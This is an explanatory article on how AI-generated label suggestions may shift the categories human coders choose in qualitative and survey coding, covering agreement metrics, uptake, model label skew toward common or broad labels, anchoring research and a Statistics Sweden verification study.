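# How AI label suggestions influence the categories human coders choose

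## What are label suggestions, and what would it mean for them to shape a category?

In social science, coding means assigning each piece of material, such as an interview, survey answer or image, to one or more categories. Engineers who build machine-learning systems do much the same work, because a model that learns to sort messages usually needs examples that people have sorted first. The person who sorts the material is the coder (machine-learning papers say "annotator"), and the category is the label (qualitative researchers say "code"). A label suggestion is a label that a model proposes for an item before the coder decides. The coder still makes the final choice, at least formally, but it is uncertain how much the suggestions change that choice.

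Label suggestions are appealing because coding is slow. An experienced researcher takes four to eight hours to code a one-hour interview, according to an estimate cited by Spinoso-Di Piano, Abbasgholizadeh Rahimi and Cheung (2023) in *Qualitative Code Suggestion*. Researchers put in those hours because coding turns transcripts into counts that people can act on. In *Motivators and Barriers to COVID-19 Vaccination Intentions Across U.S. County-Level Barriers*, Fernandez, Richmond and colleagues (2024) coded the answers of 5,499 American adults who had explained in early 2021 why they would or would not take the COVID-19 vaccine. Concerns about side effects, safety or development came up in 26.2% of answers, and concerns about access in 2.5%. A health department with those figures would probably pay for better information about the vaccine before it paid for longer clinic hours. Access concerns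 came up in 3.6% of answers in counties with high barriers to vaccination and 1.9% in the others, a gap small enough that moving relatively few answers to a neighbouring label could erase it.

The running example is a small imaginary study of the same kind. Interviewers ask the residents of a town whether they will take a new vaccine, and a coder sorts excerpts from the interviews into reasons for and against. "My mother lives with us and she's just had chemo" goes under *protecting family*, a reason for. "My cousin was in bed for three days after hers" goes under *side effects*, a reason against. "The clinic shuts before my shift ends" goes under *trouble getting an appointment*.

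A complaint that the manufacturers rushed the vaccine could be coded as a worry about the vaccine or about the people who made it, and real codebooks differ. In *Barriers to COVID-19 Vaccination*, Blazek and Bucher (2024) sorted 235 reasons that a group of US Marines gave for declining the vaccine, and they listed "rushed" among the keywords for distrust in health care. Fernandez and colleagues filed a very similar remark under side effects, safety or development. Both choices are defensible, and a suggestion can presumably influence coders most on excerpts like this one.

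### Codebooks, agreement and accuracy

A codebook lists the permitted labels and their definitions. Felner and Henderson (2022), in *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor*, say a practical codebook also explains when to use a label and when not to, with a sample quotation. For example, Blazek and Bucher's entry for distrust in health care includes "I don't trust it at all" and excludes a Marine's wish to wait and see how other people's bodies respond.

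In deductive coding, the codebook exists before the coder starts. It might include *side effects* because earlier research found them, and the coder looks for excerpts that fit. In inductive coding, the coder creates labels while reading, and might add *clinic hours* after the third complaint about night shifts. Most projects mix the two. Felner and Henderson observe that deductive labels tend to be more general than inductive ones, so a team's labels can become more general because it does more deductive coding, even if no model is involved.

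Labels also come in levels. In the town study, *side effects* and *rushed development* are narrower labels under the broad label *safety worries*.

Inter-coder agreement is how often coders give the same item the same label. The raw percentage flatters rare labels. Suppose two coders check 100 excerpts for *religious objections*, each applies the label four times, and they coincide on only two excerpts. They still agree on 96 of the 100, mostly because both left the label off. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

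κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these numbers, chance agreement is about 92% and kappa is 0.48, below the 0.61 that researchers often take as sufficient. This gap between raw agreement and kappa also occurs in practice. In *A qualitative study of COVID-19 vaccine intentions and mistrust in Black Americans*, two coders of vaccination interviews agreed on 98% of decisions on average, but the average kappa was 0.80, and kappa for one label was only 0.30.

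The F1 score measures a model's accuracy on a label by combining precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. If people put *rushed development* on ten excerpts and the model puts it on eight, six of them correctly, precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. The "true" cases are whatever the human coders decided. If those coders had already seen the model's labels, the score partly measures how well the model agrees with its own influence on them.

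### How a suggestion reaches the coder

The simplest suggestion is a single label that the coder accepts or rejects. The screen shows the complaint about the rushed vaccine with *distrust of institutions* beside it, and the coder clicks yes or no. A coder who clicks no has to find a better label, so rejecting usually takes more effort than accepting.

A ranked list suggests several labels. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, built an interface for labeling customer inquiries with 21 possible labels. It showed the five that a model rated most probable, each with a bar for its probability, and hid the other 16 behind a "View More" button. Such a list can be useful even when the model's first guess is often wrong. The weaker of their two models ranked the correct label first for 44% of inquiries and placed it in the top five for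 86%. But a label outside the top five is harder to reach, however well it fits.

Labels can also be highlighted or filled in beforehand, which is called pre-annotation, so that the coder checks labels instead of choosing them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), coders looked for errors in labels that a model had assigned. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared several ways of presenting the same suggestions to coders working on excerpts from New York conversations about health and vaccination. Some coders saw a line of text headed "Suggested tags", others saw that line with a note that the tags came from AI, and a third group saw the labels already highlighted in the form.

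A language model can also draft a codebook before coding begins. It reads some or all of the material and writes a list of labels, which the researchers then edit and apply. Coders may have no suggestions to accept or reject on individual excerpts. If the draft includes *safety worries* but not *rushed development*, the narrower reason will never appear in the results, even if a coder applies the draft conscientiously to every interview.

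### Three different movements

"The suggestions influenced the coders" can mean at least three things. Coders may choose the model's suggested labels more often than they otherwise would. They may more often choose common labels, which already cover a large share of the material. Or they may choose broader labels (broadening), such as *safety worries* where they would have picked *rushed development*. Each of these can happen without the other two, though they are easily confused.

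Suppose the town study has 100 excerpts with reasons against vaccination. The table shows an unaided baseline, which is how comparable coders label the same excerpts without suggestions. It also shows three invented outcomes, and in each one suggestions change ten decisions.

| Label | Unaided baseline | Towards the model only | Towards common labels only | Towards broader labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
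| Side effects | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Rushed development | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Distrust of institutions | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Trouble getting an appointment | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety worries (general) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Suggestions can move coders' choices towards the model alone. For example, a model might propose *trouble getting an appointment* whenever a speaker mentions a clinic, and coders might follow it on ten excerpts that they would otherwise have filed under *side effects*. The count for a rare, narrow label would double, and the most common label would lose ten excerpts. Something similar happened in Schroeder and colleagues' study of reasons for vaccination. Coders applied *basing decisions on data* to 4 of 200 excerpts when they worked unaided, and to 19 when they saw text suggestions from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI.

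Suggestions could move coders towards common labels without increasing their agreement with the model or making their labels broader. Suppose the model proposes *rushed development* for ten excerpts that unaided coders label *distrust of institutions*. The coders reject the proposal, but it makes them doubt their own reading, so they choose *side effects*, the label they use most, which is no broader than *distrust of institutions*.

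Broadening alone could result from compromise. If the model suggests *side effects* and the coder leans towards *rushed development*, the general label that covers both may seem safe. A coder who chooses it has not adopted the model's label. The general label was also the least used of the five.

In real data, these movements will seldom be so easy to separate. When the model suggests the most common label and coders follow it, they move towards both the model and the common label. Broader labels are also used more often because they fit more excerpts. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues describe two coders who worked through the same 15 health interviews. One created 207 specific labels and used each on about 4 passages, while the other created 23 more abstract labels and used each on about 19. A rise in the count of a broad label therefore cannot show whether coders moved towards the model's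 suggestions, towards common labels or towards broader ones. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what the model suggested for each changed decision, how common the chosen label was in the baseline, and whether it is a broader label that includes the one unaided coders gave.

### Acceptance and uptake

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how much the suggestions moved coders towards the model's labels. Say the coders in the town study accept 85 of 100 suggestions. If coders who never saw the suggestions would have chosen the same label for 80 of those 85 excerpts, the model changed about 5 decisions. If they would have chosen the same label for only 45, it changed about 40. The acceptance rate is 85% in both cases, but in the first it mostly reflects good suggestions.

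Uptake is the share of decisions in which a coder follows the suggestion because the model showed it. Nobody can observe that "because" directly, so researchers estimate it by subtraction:

uptake ≈ match with the suggestions when coders see them − match with the same suggestions when coders do not

The result is a net figure. Coders who react against a suggestion that they would have agreed with unprompted pull it down.

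Research on AI advice outside coding shows that people's decisions can match an AI's far more often than its advice changes them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged items such as skin lesions, product reviews and news headlines. Human and AI judgements already matched in about two-thirds of cases before the advice had any effect. When they differed, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. Assuming that people who already agreed with the AI kept their answers, these figures imply that final decisions matched the AI's in a little over three-quarters of cases, while the advice changed about one decision in ten.

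That literature has two measures of its own, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. In one task in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where several AI advisers gave the same answer, the agreement fraction was 0.91 and the switch fraction was 0.56.

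The switch fraction requires a first answer, given before the coder sees the suggestion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected a first answer by having people decide, see the advice and then decide again. A coder who opens an excerpt with a label already highlighted has given no first answer, so the comparison has to come from a separate unaided group, such as the one Schroeder and colleagues recruited. The two groups contain different people, who would disagree on some excerpts anyway, so it takes a fair number of coders to separate the effect of the suggestions from ordinary variation. This design also gives only a rate for the group and cannot identify which of one coder's decisions the model changed.

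Adopting a suggested label is not necessarily a mistake, since the suggestion can remind a coder of a fitting label they had overlooked. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked two people with experience in qualitative research to judge models' suggestions. These judges found, on average, about three times as many relevant labels per passage as the original coders had assigned. A coder who adds one of those labels after seeing it suggested has been influenced, but the influence may quite possibly have improved the coding.

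Two biases can also lead to the same result. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to a value or answer seen first. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. Both would draw coders towards whatever label the model shows. If these were the only effects of suggestions, coders would shift towards common or broad labels only where the model proposed such labels more often than unaided coders use them.

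## Why would a model's suggestions favour common or broad labels?

Even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities can suggest common or broad labels too often, because the coder sees only a small part of what the model computed.

### From probabilities to a suggestion

A classifier is a model that sorts items into a fixed set of labels. It turns the words of an excerpt into numbers and uses them to compute a score for each label. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which the interface treats as probabilities. The coder sees only the most probable label or the top few.

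Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues trained classifiers on the interviews a coder had already finished, then ranked that coder's labels by score for each passage in the remaining interviews. They also gave the list of labels to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, and treated the order in which it named them as its ranking. None of these systems could propose a label the coder had not yet used, and they did poorly at flagging passages that needed a new one.

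Class imbalance, where some labels have far more training examples than others, also puts rare labels at a disadvantage. Suppose *side effects* covers 40% of the training excerpts in the town study and *religious objections* covers 2%. *Side effects* is then 20 times as likely before the wording of an excerpt is taken into account. *Religious objections* becomes the more likely label only if the wording is more than 20 times as typical of it as of *side effects*. This is a sound way to weigh evidence if the new interviews resemble the old ones, but it means that vague excerpts get the common label.

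### How a single best guess can halve a rare label

Take 100 excerpts in which residents say something like "I'm not putting that in my body". Coders who have read the whole interviews know that 60 of these people fear *side effects* and 40 have *religious objections*. The model has only the excerpts, which look alike, so it gives each one a probability of 0.60 for *side effects* and 0.40 for *religious objections*.

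Although those probabilities are exactly right, the best single guess for every excerpt is *side effects*, which is correct for 60 of them. Guessing each label in proportion to its probability would be correct for only about 52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A developer who wants the most accurate suggestions will therefore build a system that never suggests *religious objections* for these excerpts.

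Now suppose coders follow the suggestion half the time and otherwise judge correctly. Of the 40 excerpts about religion, 20 end up under *side effects*. The rare label falls from 40 to 20 and the common one rises from 60 to 80. In general:

final share = (1 − uptake) × unaided share + uptake × suggested share

For *religious objections*, this gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0% = 20%. Uptake here must be measured only on excerpts where the coder and model would otherwise disagree, as with the switch fraction. Measured across all 100 excerpts, it would be only 20%. The formula also assumes that coders follow all kinds of suggestions equally readily. If they are more alert to mistakes about religion, the rare label loses less.

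The same formula can be written as a change:

change in share = uptake × (suggested share − unaided share)

Coders use a label less when the model suggests it less often than they would choose it themselves, but this doesn't happen to every rare label. If look-alike excerpts split evenly between two labels, neither label is more common, and the model chooses between them based on some trivial difference. Excerpts that fit a rare label can also have distinctive wording. "The clinic shuts before my shift ends" is plainly about *trouble getting an appointment*, however few people say it. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a label's clarity and concreteness predicted GPT-4's performance better than the size of the codebook did.

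The model may even overuse a rare label. If unaided coders choose the label for 4% of excerpts and the model suggests it for 20%, its share triples to 12% when coders follow the model's suggestions half the time and otherwise choose as they would unaided.

A list of two suggestions would also have kept *religious objections* on the screen in the example. Cutting the list to one label causes the loss, which can continue after the project ends if someone retrains the model on the coders' answers.

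### How skewed are models' labels in practice?

Several studies have compared the labels that models and people each assign on their own to the same material. They found plenty of skew in the models' labels, but it did not consistently favour common labels.

von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, gave three language models 5,072 answers to a German survey question about why people took part in the survey. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo) had to choose one of 22 labels for each answer. They did very well on the three most common reasons, which were the payment, interest and fun, with F1 scores around 0.9. For most other reasons, accuracy tended to fall as the label became rarer, though *anonymity* and *routine* were exceptions.

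That looks like the pattern in the worked example, except that the shares of the three common labels stayed close to the human ones. The share that other labels lost went instead to labels such as *curiosity* and *tell opinion*, depending on the model. After the team trained GPT-4o further on 4,048 human-coded answers, its labels for the remaining 1,024 matched the human distribution.

Models favoured common labels much more strongly in *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Bengali social media comments. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled 500 comments that people had also labelled. People put 291 of the comments under *Other*, the most common topic. On average, the models used *Other* 1.22 times as often as people did, and *Technology* 0.41 times as often. They marked comments as hateful 0.30 times as often as people did, and as sarcastic 0.38 times as often.

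The models had instructions to choose *Other*, *Neutral* or *No* when a comment was unclear. The human coders had the same rule, so it cannot by itself explain the gap, but it did give the models a default for every doubtful case. Von der Heyde's team told their models to make a best guess even when it was hard, and those models underused *Other*, although it was among the five labels that people chose most. The instruction about doubtful cases may well matter more than how common a label is. In the Bengali results, *Other* is both the broadest and the most common topic label, so those results cannot separate a preference for broad labels from a preference for common ones.

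Claude was a large exception to the averages. It used *Other* for only 169 comments. It put 191 comments under *National*, compared with 96 for people, and rated 231 as negative, compared with 90 for people. A coder who followed Claude's suggestions would have moved away from the most common label.

Further training can change which labels a model overuses. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) compared two versions of a language model called LLaDA on 20 topics in Reuters news stories. The basic version overused *earn*, the label for company earnings, and underused most of the rare topics, although it overused *livestock*. The version trained further to follow instructions had a smaller average gap between its label rates and the true rates (5.54%, compared with 10.45%), but it applied *trade* far too often.

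Models that answer yes or no for each label separately can assign rare labels too often, because choosing one label doesn't rule out another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments break a rule. A model correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which adds 198. It flags 288 comments in total, nearly three times the true number of violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms account for most of the error when a category is rare.

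Turner (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, reported how GPT-4o applied 49 labels to 48 excerpts from a discussion among medical students, deciding on each label separately. People had applied a label 122 times and GPT-4o did so 151 times, partly because it inferred too much from the students' tone and coded features they wished for as features they had used. Raw agreement still averaged 96%. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) points out that even F1 and kappa can hide a systematic change in how often a model uses a label, so the counts themselves need comparing.

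### When a broad label outscores the narrow ones

Suppose the codebook for the town study allows both *safety worries* and the narrower labels beneath it. When a resident says "nobody knows what it does to you", the model assigns probabilities of 0.35 to *side effects*, 0.30 to *rushed development* and 0.25 to *unknown ingredients*. The remaining 0.10 is shared among labels unrelated to safety. Any excerpt that fits one of the three narrower labels also fits *safety worries*, so the probability of *safety worries* is 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.90.

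A parent label is always at least as probable as any of its children. If the interface shows only labels with a probability above 0.5, and *safety worries* passes that threshold but its children don't, the coder sees only *safety worries*. That suggestion is very likely correct, but it is less specific than the label the coder could have chosen.

Some designers want models to favour broad labels when narrower ones are uncertain. *Confident AI* (2022) describes a method that starts from the most probable narrow label and moves up the hierarchy until the probability passes a threshold. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) gives the example of a photograph of a Labrador, where a model may be unsure of the breed but confident that the animal is a dog. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022) argues that a correct but less specific answer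 is better for users' confidence than a specific answer that is wrong.

The threshold sets how much detail the system gives up for accuracy. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.80 to 0.87 at the finer levels of its hierarchy with a threshold of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracies were 0.85 to 0.92, but fewer insects received a label at those levels. *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* (2024) notes that any classifier is perfectly accurate if the top category is the only one left. Similarly, if a model labeled every excerpt about the town's objections *reason against*, the labels would all be correct but wouldn't distinguish one objection from another.

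In the identification app iNaturalist, people upload photographs of plants and animals, and a model suggests what they are. According to iNaturalist's *Identification Tool Suggestions*, an early version placed a broader group, such as a genus or family, above the list of species and encouraged users to tap that group. The system could offer a broader group 77% of the time, and the group was right in 93% of those cases. The top species suggestion was right 57% of the time.

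Some suggestions later became even broader because rare species had too few example photographs. iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates* explains that the developers pooled these photographs under the genus or family, so the model could recognise the group but could not suggest the rare species by name.

A model can favour broad labels only if its list includes both broad and specific ones. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) distinguishes tasks that allow an answer at any level from tasks that require the most specific one. For example, an international classification of occupations places fortune-tellers under "personal service workers". If the task requires the specific occupation, the model can't suggest the broader group, however probable it is.

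Many general-sounding labels are not parents of the more specific ones. Von der Heyde's team used a survey codebook with the labels *help science*, *help politicians*, *help society* and *help, not further specified*. The last label covers only answers that don't say who benefits, so its probability is not the sum of the others and may well be the lowest of the four. If a classifier treats a list of parent and child labels as competing options, softmax divides the probability among them, so a parent is no longer guaranteed to rank above its children.

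Broad labels can be easier to predict in a flat list because they have more examples. On a standard ranking score, the systems that Spinoso-Di Piano's team built ranked the original labels 58% better on average for the coder with 23 abstract labels than for the coder with 207 specific ones. Some of that gap comes from having fewer wrong labels to choose from. Even so, a coder who prefers narrow labels will probably get worse suggestions.

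### Labels that a language model writes itself

A language model that writes its own labels generates them word by word. It doesn't rank a fixed list or add up probabilities for a parent category, so if its labels are broad, the cause must be its training, the prompt or what the team does with the output.

The clearest measurement of a general tendency to give broad names comes from images. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, to name the main object in photographs. When the correct answer was a particular car or aircraft model, 74.5% of its answers were correct but far too general, and only 3.9% matched exactly. Adding "Be specific" to the prompt cut the share of overly general answers to 45.6% but raised the share of wrong answers from 8.1% to 11.0%.

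The model could often produce more specific labels than it usually gave. When the researchers ran it 64 times on each image and kept the best answer, about a third of the answers were at least as specific as the correct label. They suspect that the model favours general words because these are much more frequent in its training data. The study tested one small model on photographs, so the percentages may not apply to interviews.

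With text, the prompt seems to matter most. In *Processes Matter*, Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o code 127 chat messages between the designers of a physics app and the teachers who used it. They varied the coding procedure but kept the research question and background information the same. Three theme-level procedures, in which the model labeled clusters of similar messages or whole stretches of conversation, produced 23, 47 and 60 labels. Two item-level procedures, in which the model worked message by message, produced 240 and 282.

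The labels differed in breadth as well as number. One designer wrote that mechanics experiments would have to wait until the team had finished electromagnetism. For this comment, a theme-level procedure gave the label *future plans*, and an item-level one gave *set timeline for mechanics experiments*. The researchers judged 5.0% to 8.7% of the theme-level labels too broad to be useful, and 2.5% of the item-level ones. Each theme-level percentage represents only two or three labels, so the difference in the number of labels is the firmer result.

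Chen and colleagues suggest that training teaches chat models to stop after a reasonable-looking number of items. GPT-4o found five labels in a conversation of five messages and only nine in a conversation of 42. The prompt can also raise the number. In Turner's study, GPT-4o wrote 137 labels where people had agreed on 49, but the prompt had asked for one to three labels for each of 48 excerpts, or at most 144. The model's list still lacked 21 of the 49 human labels, and two reviewers judged 58 of its 137 labels unreasonable.

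Models' suggestions also follow a message's literal wording closely. Chen's team looked at labels that only people or only the model had found and that seemed likely to add substantially to the analysis. Of the model's 12, 11 were based on what the message literally discussed. Of the eight from people, six were based on the message's role in the conversation, such as a user changing the subject without replying. Reruns with other models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, did not recover labels based on conversational role. But a label that follows the wording closely isn't necessarily broad. The item-level procedure also produced *Augmented Reality*, which the researchers thought too specific for their question.

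Material too long for one prompt goes through another step that can remove detail. According to *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026), the usual practice is to split the material, generate topics for each part and merge them into one list. The merging method in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (Chen, Lotsos and colleagues, 2024) first joins labels with very similar wording and keeps the shorter one. If *rushed development* replaces *rushed development for profit*, the residents' suspicion about money disappears from the list.

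How broad the suggested labels are depends heavily on the software. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, tested two systems on 2,000 invented science-fiction summaries built around 16 themes. TopicGPT reduced them to *Science and Technology* and three subtopics, while LLooM produced 269 topics. On summaries of US congressional bills, TopicGPT produced more topics (73) than LLooM (44).

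Familiarity with the usual categories may explain part of TopicGPT's reversal. A model may write detailed labels for subjects whose categories it can already list, and more general labels for other subjects. When Li's team asked GPT-4 to list likely topics without showing it any documents, more than 95% of its topics for the bills were in the official list, but none of its topics for the science fiction matched the themes the researchers had chosen.

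Models may not write broader labels than people do. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who did not know the source of the labels preferred the model's in 58 of 95 comparisons and called some of the human labels overly broad or generic. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) found that human coders often made their labels needlessly complicated but did better than models on difficult sentences.

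A newer model has narrowed the gap with people on at least one measure. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared how GPT-5 and human coders grouped survey answers, using a score on which 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance. GPT-5 scored 0.61 for labels and 0.54 for the larger themes, compared with 0.68 for the human coders' own consistency. The score does not measure whether the remaining disagreements came from broader labels or just different ones.

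## Why do people accept a suggested label they would not have chosen?

A model's tendency to suggest certain labels affects the results only if coders accept its suggestions. Suppose a resident in the town study says, "They made it in ten months, and somebody's getting very rich." A coder working alone would label this *rushed development*, but accepts *distrust of institutions* when the model suggests it.

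At least five things could explain that choice. Anchoring may have kept the coder's judgement close to the first label they saw. They may have wanted to save effort, since accepting is quicker than searching the codebook. They may have found the suggested label acceptable and not looked for the best one. They may have trusted the model more than their own reading. Or they may have learned from the suggestion, which drew their attention to the remark about money.

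The coder clicks the same button in each case, so a log of accepted suggestions can't reveal the reason. But the explanations make different predictions about what would weaken the influence:

| Explanation | The suggestion should have less influence if |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | the coder settles on a label before seeing it |
| Saving effort | rejecting it is as easy as accepting it, or accuracy pays better |
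| Testing whether it is acceptable | the coder has to compare it with other labels |
| Trust in the source | the coder has a low opinion of the source |
| Learning | it is wrong, or the coder already knows the material and codebook well |

Several of these can operate at once. A tired coder who trusts the model has two reasons to accept.

### Anchoring, from numbers to labels

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

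People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little. By the same logic, coders who work without suggestions may anchor on the first label that comes to mind, so an unaided baseline isn't necessarily free of anchoring.

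Later research confirmed that anchoring is strong, though not in all conditions. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, this means the average estimate after a high number is above about 80% of the estimates after a low one. But results varied a great deal, and the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when participants had an incentive to be accurate. This does not fit well with the wheel of fortune experiment, where a random number had a strong effect and payment made no difference. The weaker effect of random numbers is also little comfort for a coding team, because a model's suggestions are usually relevant and often right.

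Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. *Anchoring Revisited* (2014) describes four accounts:

- People start at the anchor and adjust too little.
- They treat the anchor as a hint, because a cooperative questioner would mention a plausible number.
- A large number makes other large numbers come to mind.
- People test whether the anchor is the right answer, and mostly think of evidence that it is. Someone who considers whether Germany's average temperature is above or below 20°C may think of hot summers.

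The last account applies most easily to labels. A coder who sees *distrust of institutions* looks for distrust in the excerpt and finds it in "somebody's getting very rich." The excerpt also contains a complaint about speed, but the coder has less reason to dwell on it. The second account overlaps with trust, since under that account people treat the anchor as information.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested the first account in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They reasoned that, if it were right, people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. Their four studies, with 898 participants in total, found no such effect, and two of them found no anchoring.

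Anchoring doesn't seem to require trust in the anchor's source. In Langeborg and Eriksson (2016), *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, participants estimated ages and quantities and answered general knowledge questions. Some were told that the anchors were random, some that they came from an expert, and the rest were given no explanation. Some participants also worked under extra mental load. Anchoring was large for every type of question, and neither the stated source nor the load changed it. If label suggestions worked the same way, telling coders that a model is unreliable would not protect them from its influence.

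Most theories of anchoring don't predict how large the effect will be. Turner and Schley (2016) made this criticism in *The anchor integration model* and built a model to measure the size of the effect, with one version for comparing groups and another for comparing individuals. The wheel experiment gives a cruder measure. Its two numbers were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so estimates moved by about a third of a point for each extra point on the wheel.

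Labels have no numerical scale, so a coder cannot move a third of the way from *rushed development* to *distrust of institutions*. A suggestion can instead change the share of coders who switch labels, but the research on numbers does not predict that share. Coders could also reject the suggested label and choose one close to it, though how close it is depends on how they think the categories relate.

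### Saving effort and settling for a label that fits

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the benefit of doing the work themselves against the effort it takes. For example, people rarely use automatic email replies for an important message to their boss.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal model. In simplified form, a coder who cares only about the payoff accepts a suggestion without working through the excerpt when:

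(chance of being right alone − chance that the suggestion is right) × value of a right label < cost of the effort

Say a coder is right 90% of the time alone and the model is right 80% of the time. A correct label is worth 10 cents to the coder, and the effort of reading the excerpt properly is equivalent to losing 2 cents. Reading it raises the chance of a correct label by 10 percentage points, which is worth only 1 cent, less than the effort. The coder therefore accepts the suggestion without any bias, even knowing that the model is less accurate. The team that hired the coder may value a correct label at far more than 10 cents, in which case it would be better off if the coder read the excerpt.

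In the model, coders can only accept the suggestion or solve the problem from scratch. Real coders can also read the excerpt, check whether the suggested label fits, and stop there if it does. Coders who do this will reject absurd suggestions that someone who clicks without reading would accept, but they will still accept a plausible label when a better one is available.

Research on numerical estimates offers some support for this kind of stopping. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) reports that people who adjust from a starting value tend to stop once they reach a plausible answer, unless they are able and willing to look for a more accurate one. However, those participants had produced the starting values themselves, whereas coders receive the suggested label from an AI.

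A coder who stops at an acceptable label would also favour broad labels. *Safety worries* covers more excerpts than *side effects*, so a coder who checks only whether a suggestion fits will accept the broad label more often, even when the narrower one would be more useful. Anchoring and trust, by contrast, would draw the coder as strongly to a narrow suggestion as to a broad one.

A preference for common labels could instead come from how easily coders recall examples of them. Tversky and Kahneman note that people usually recall examples of large categories more easily than examples of small ones. A coder who has already filed 40 excerpts under *side effects* can easily remember some of them, and the next doubtful excerpt may seem to resemble one. Applying this finding to coding is a conjecture, since the research was about how people estimate frequencies. The explanation would also apply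 to coders who never see a suggestion.

### Checking other people's codes at Statistics Sweden

Statistical offices had the same problem decades before language models, with codes assigned by people instead of a model. Clerks turn written census answers about jobs and employers into code numbers. This took more than 300 person-years in Sweden's 1970 census, according to *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986). To catch errors, an office can have a second person review each answer alongside the first person's code and change the code if it seems wrong. Statisticians call this dependent verification because the checker's judgement depends partly on the code already there.

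Statistics Sweden largely took the method for granted until 1967, when it evaluated the coding of the 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms that verifiers had already checked. A code counted as correct if at least two of them chose it, and an expert decided the cases where all three differed. Statistics Sweden then compared the correct codes with the original codes and with the codes after checking.

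One variable, a person's relationship to the head of the household, has a one-digit code. In the sample that Lyberg describes in detail, checking reduced the original coders' errors on this variable from 19 to 9, or by 53%. Industry, which has a three-digit code, was much harder, and checking reduced errors from 80 to 53, or by only 34%. The checking cost more than a fifth as much as the original coding.

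The figure for industry probably makes the verifiers look worse than they were. Suppose two of the three skilled coders put a workshop under manufacturing and the third put it under repairs. If the original coder also chose repairs, the study counted an error, and if the verifier left that code alone, it counted a missed error, even though one of the best coders available had made the same choice. Lyberg calls it "a dubious procedure" to charge a coder with an error in such cases.

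In a hypothetical case where 20 of the 53 remaining "errors" were defensible codes of this kind, the verifiers would have removed 27 of 60 real errors, or 45% rather than 34%. The problem hardly arises for relationship to the head of the household, where the skilled coders disagreed on 5 of 1,152 cases, compared with 78 of 553 for industry. Some of the gap between 53% for relationship and 34% for industry may therefore come from how the study defined the correct code. Chance could also account for the gap, since the easier variable had only 19 errors.

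The evaluation also leaves unclear how many errors survived because the verifier saw the first code, since a vague job description can mislead two people in the same way even if neither sees the other's answer. To find out, the office would have needed a comparison with verifiers who coded the same forms without seeing the first code. Without that comparison, the Swedish figures measure something closer to acceptance than to uptake.

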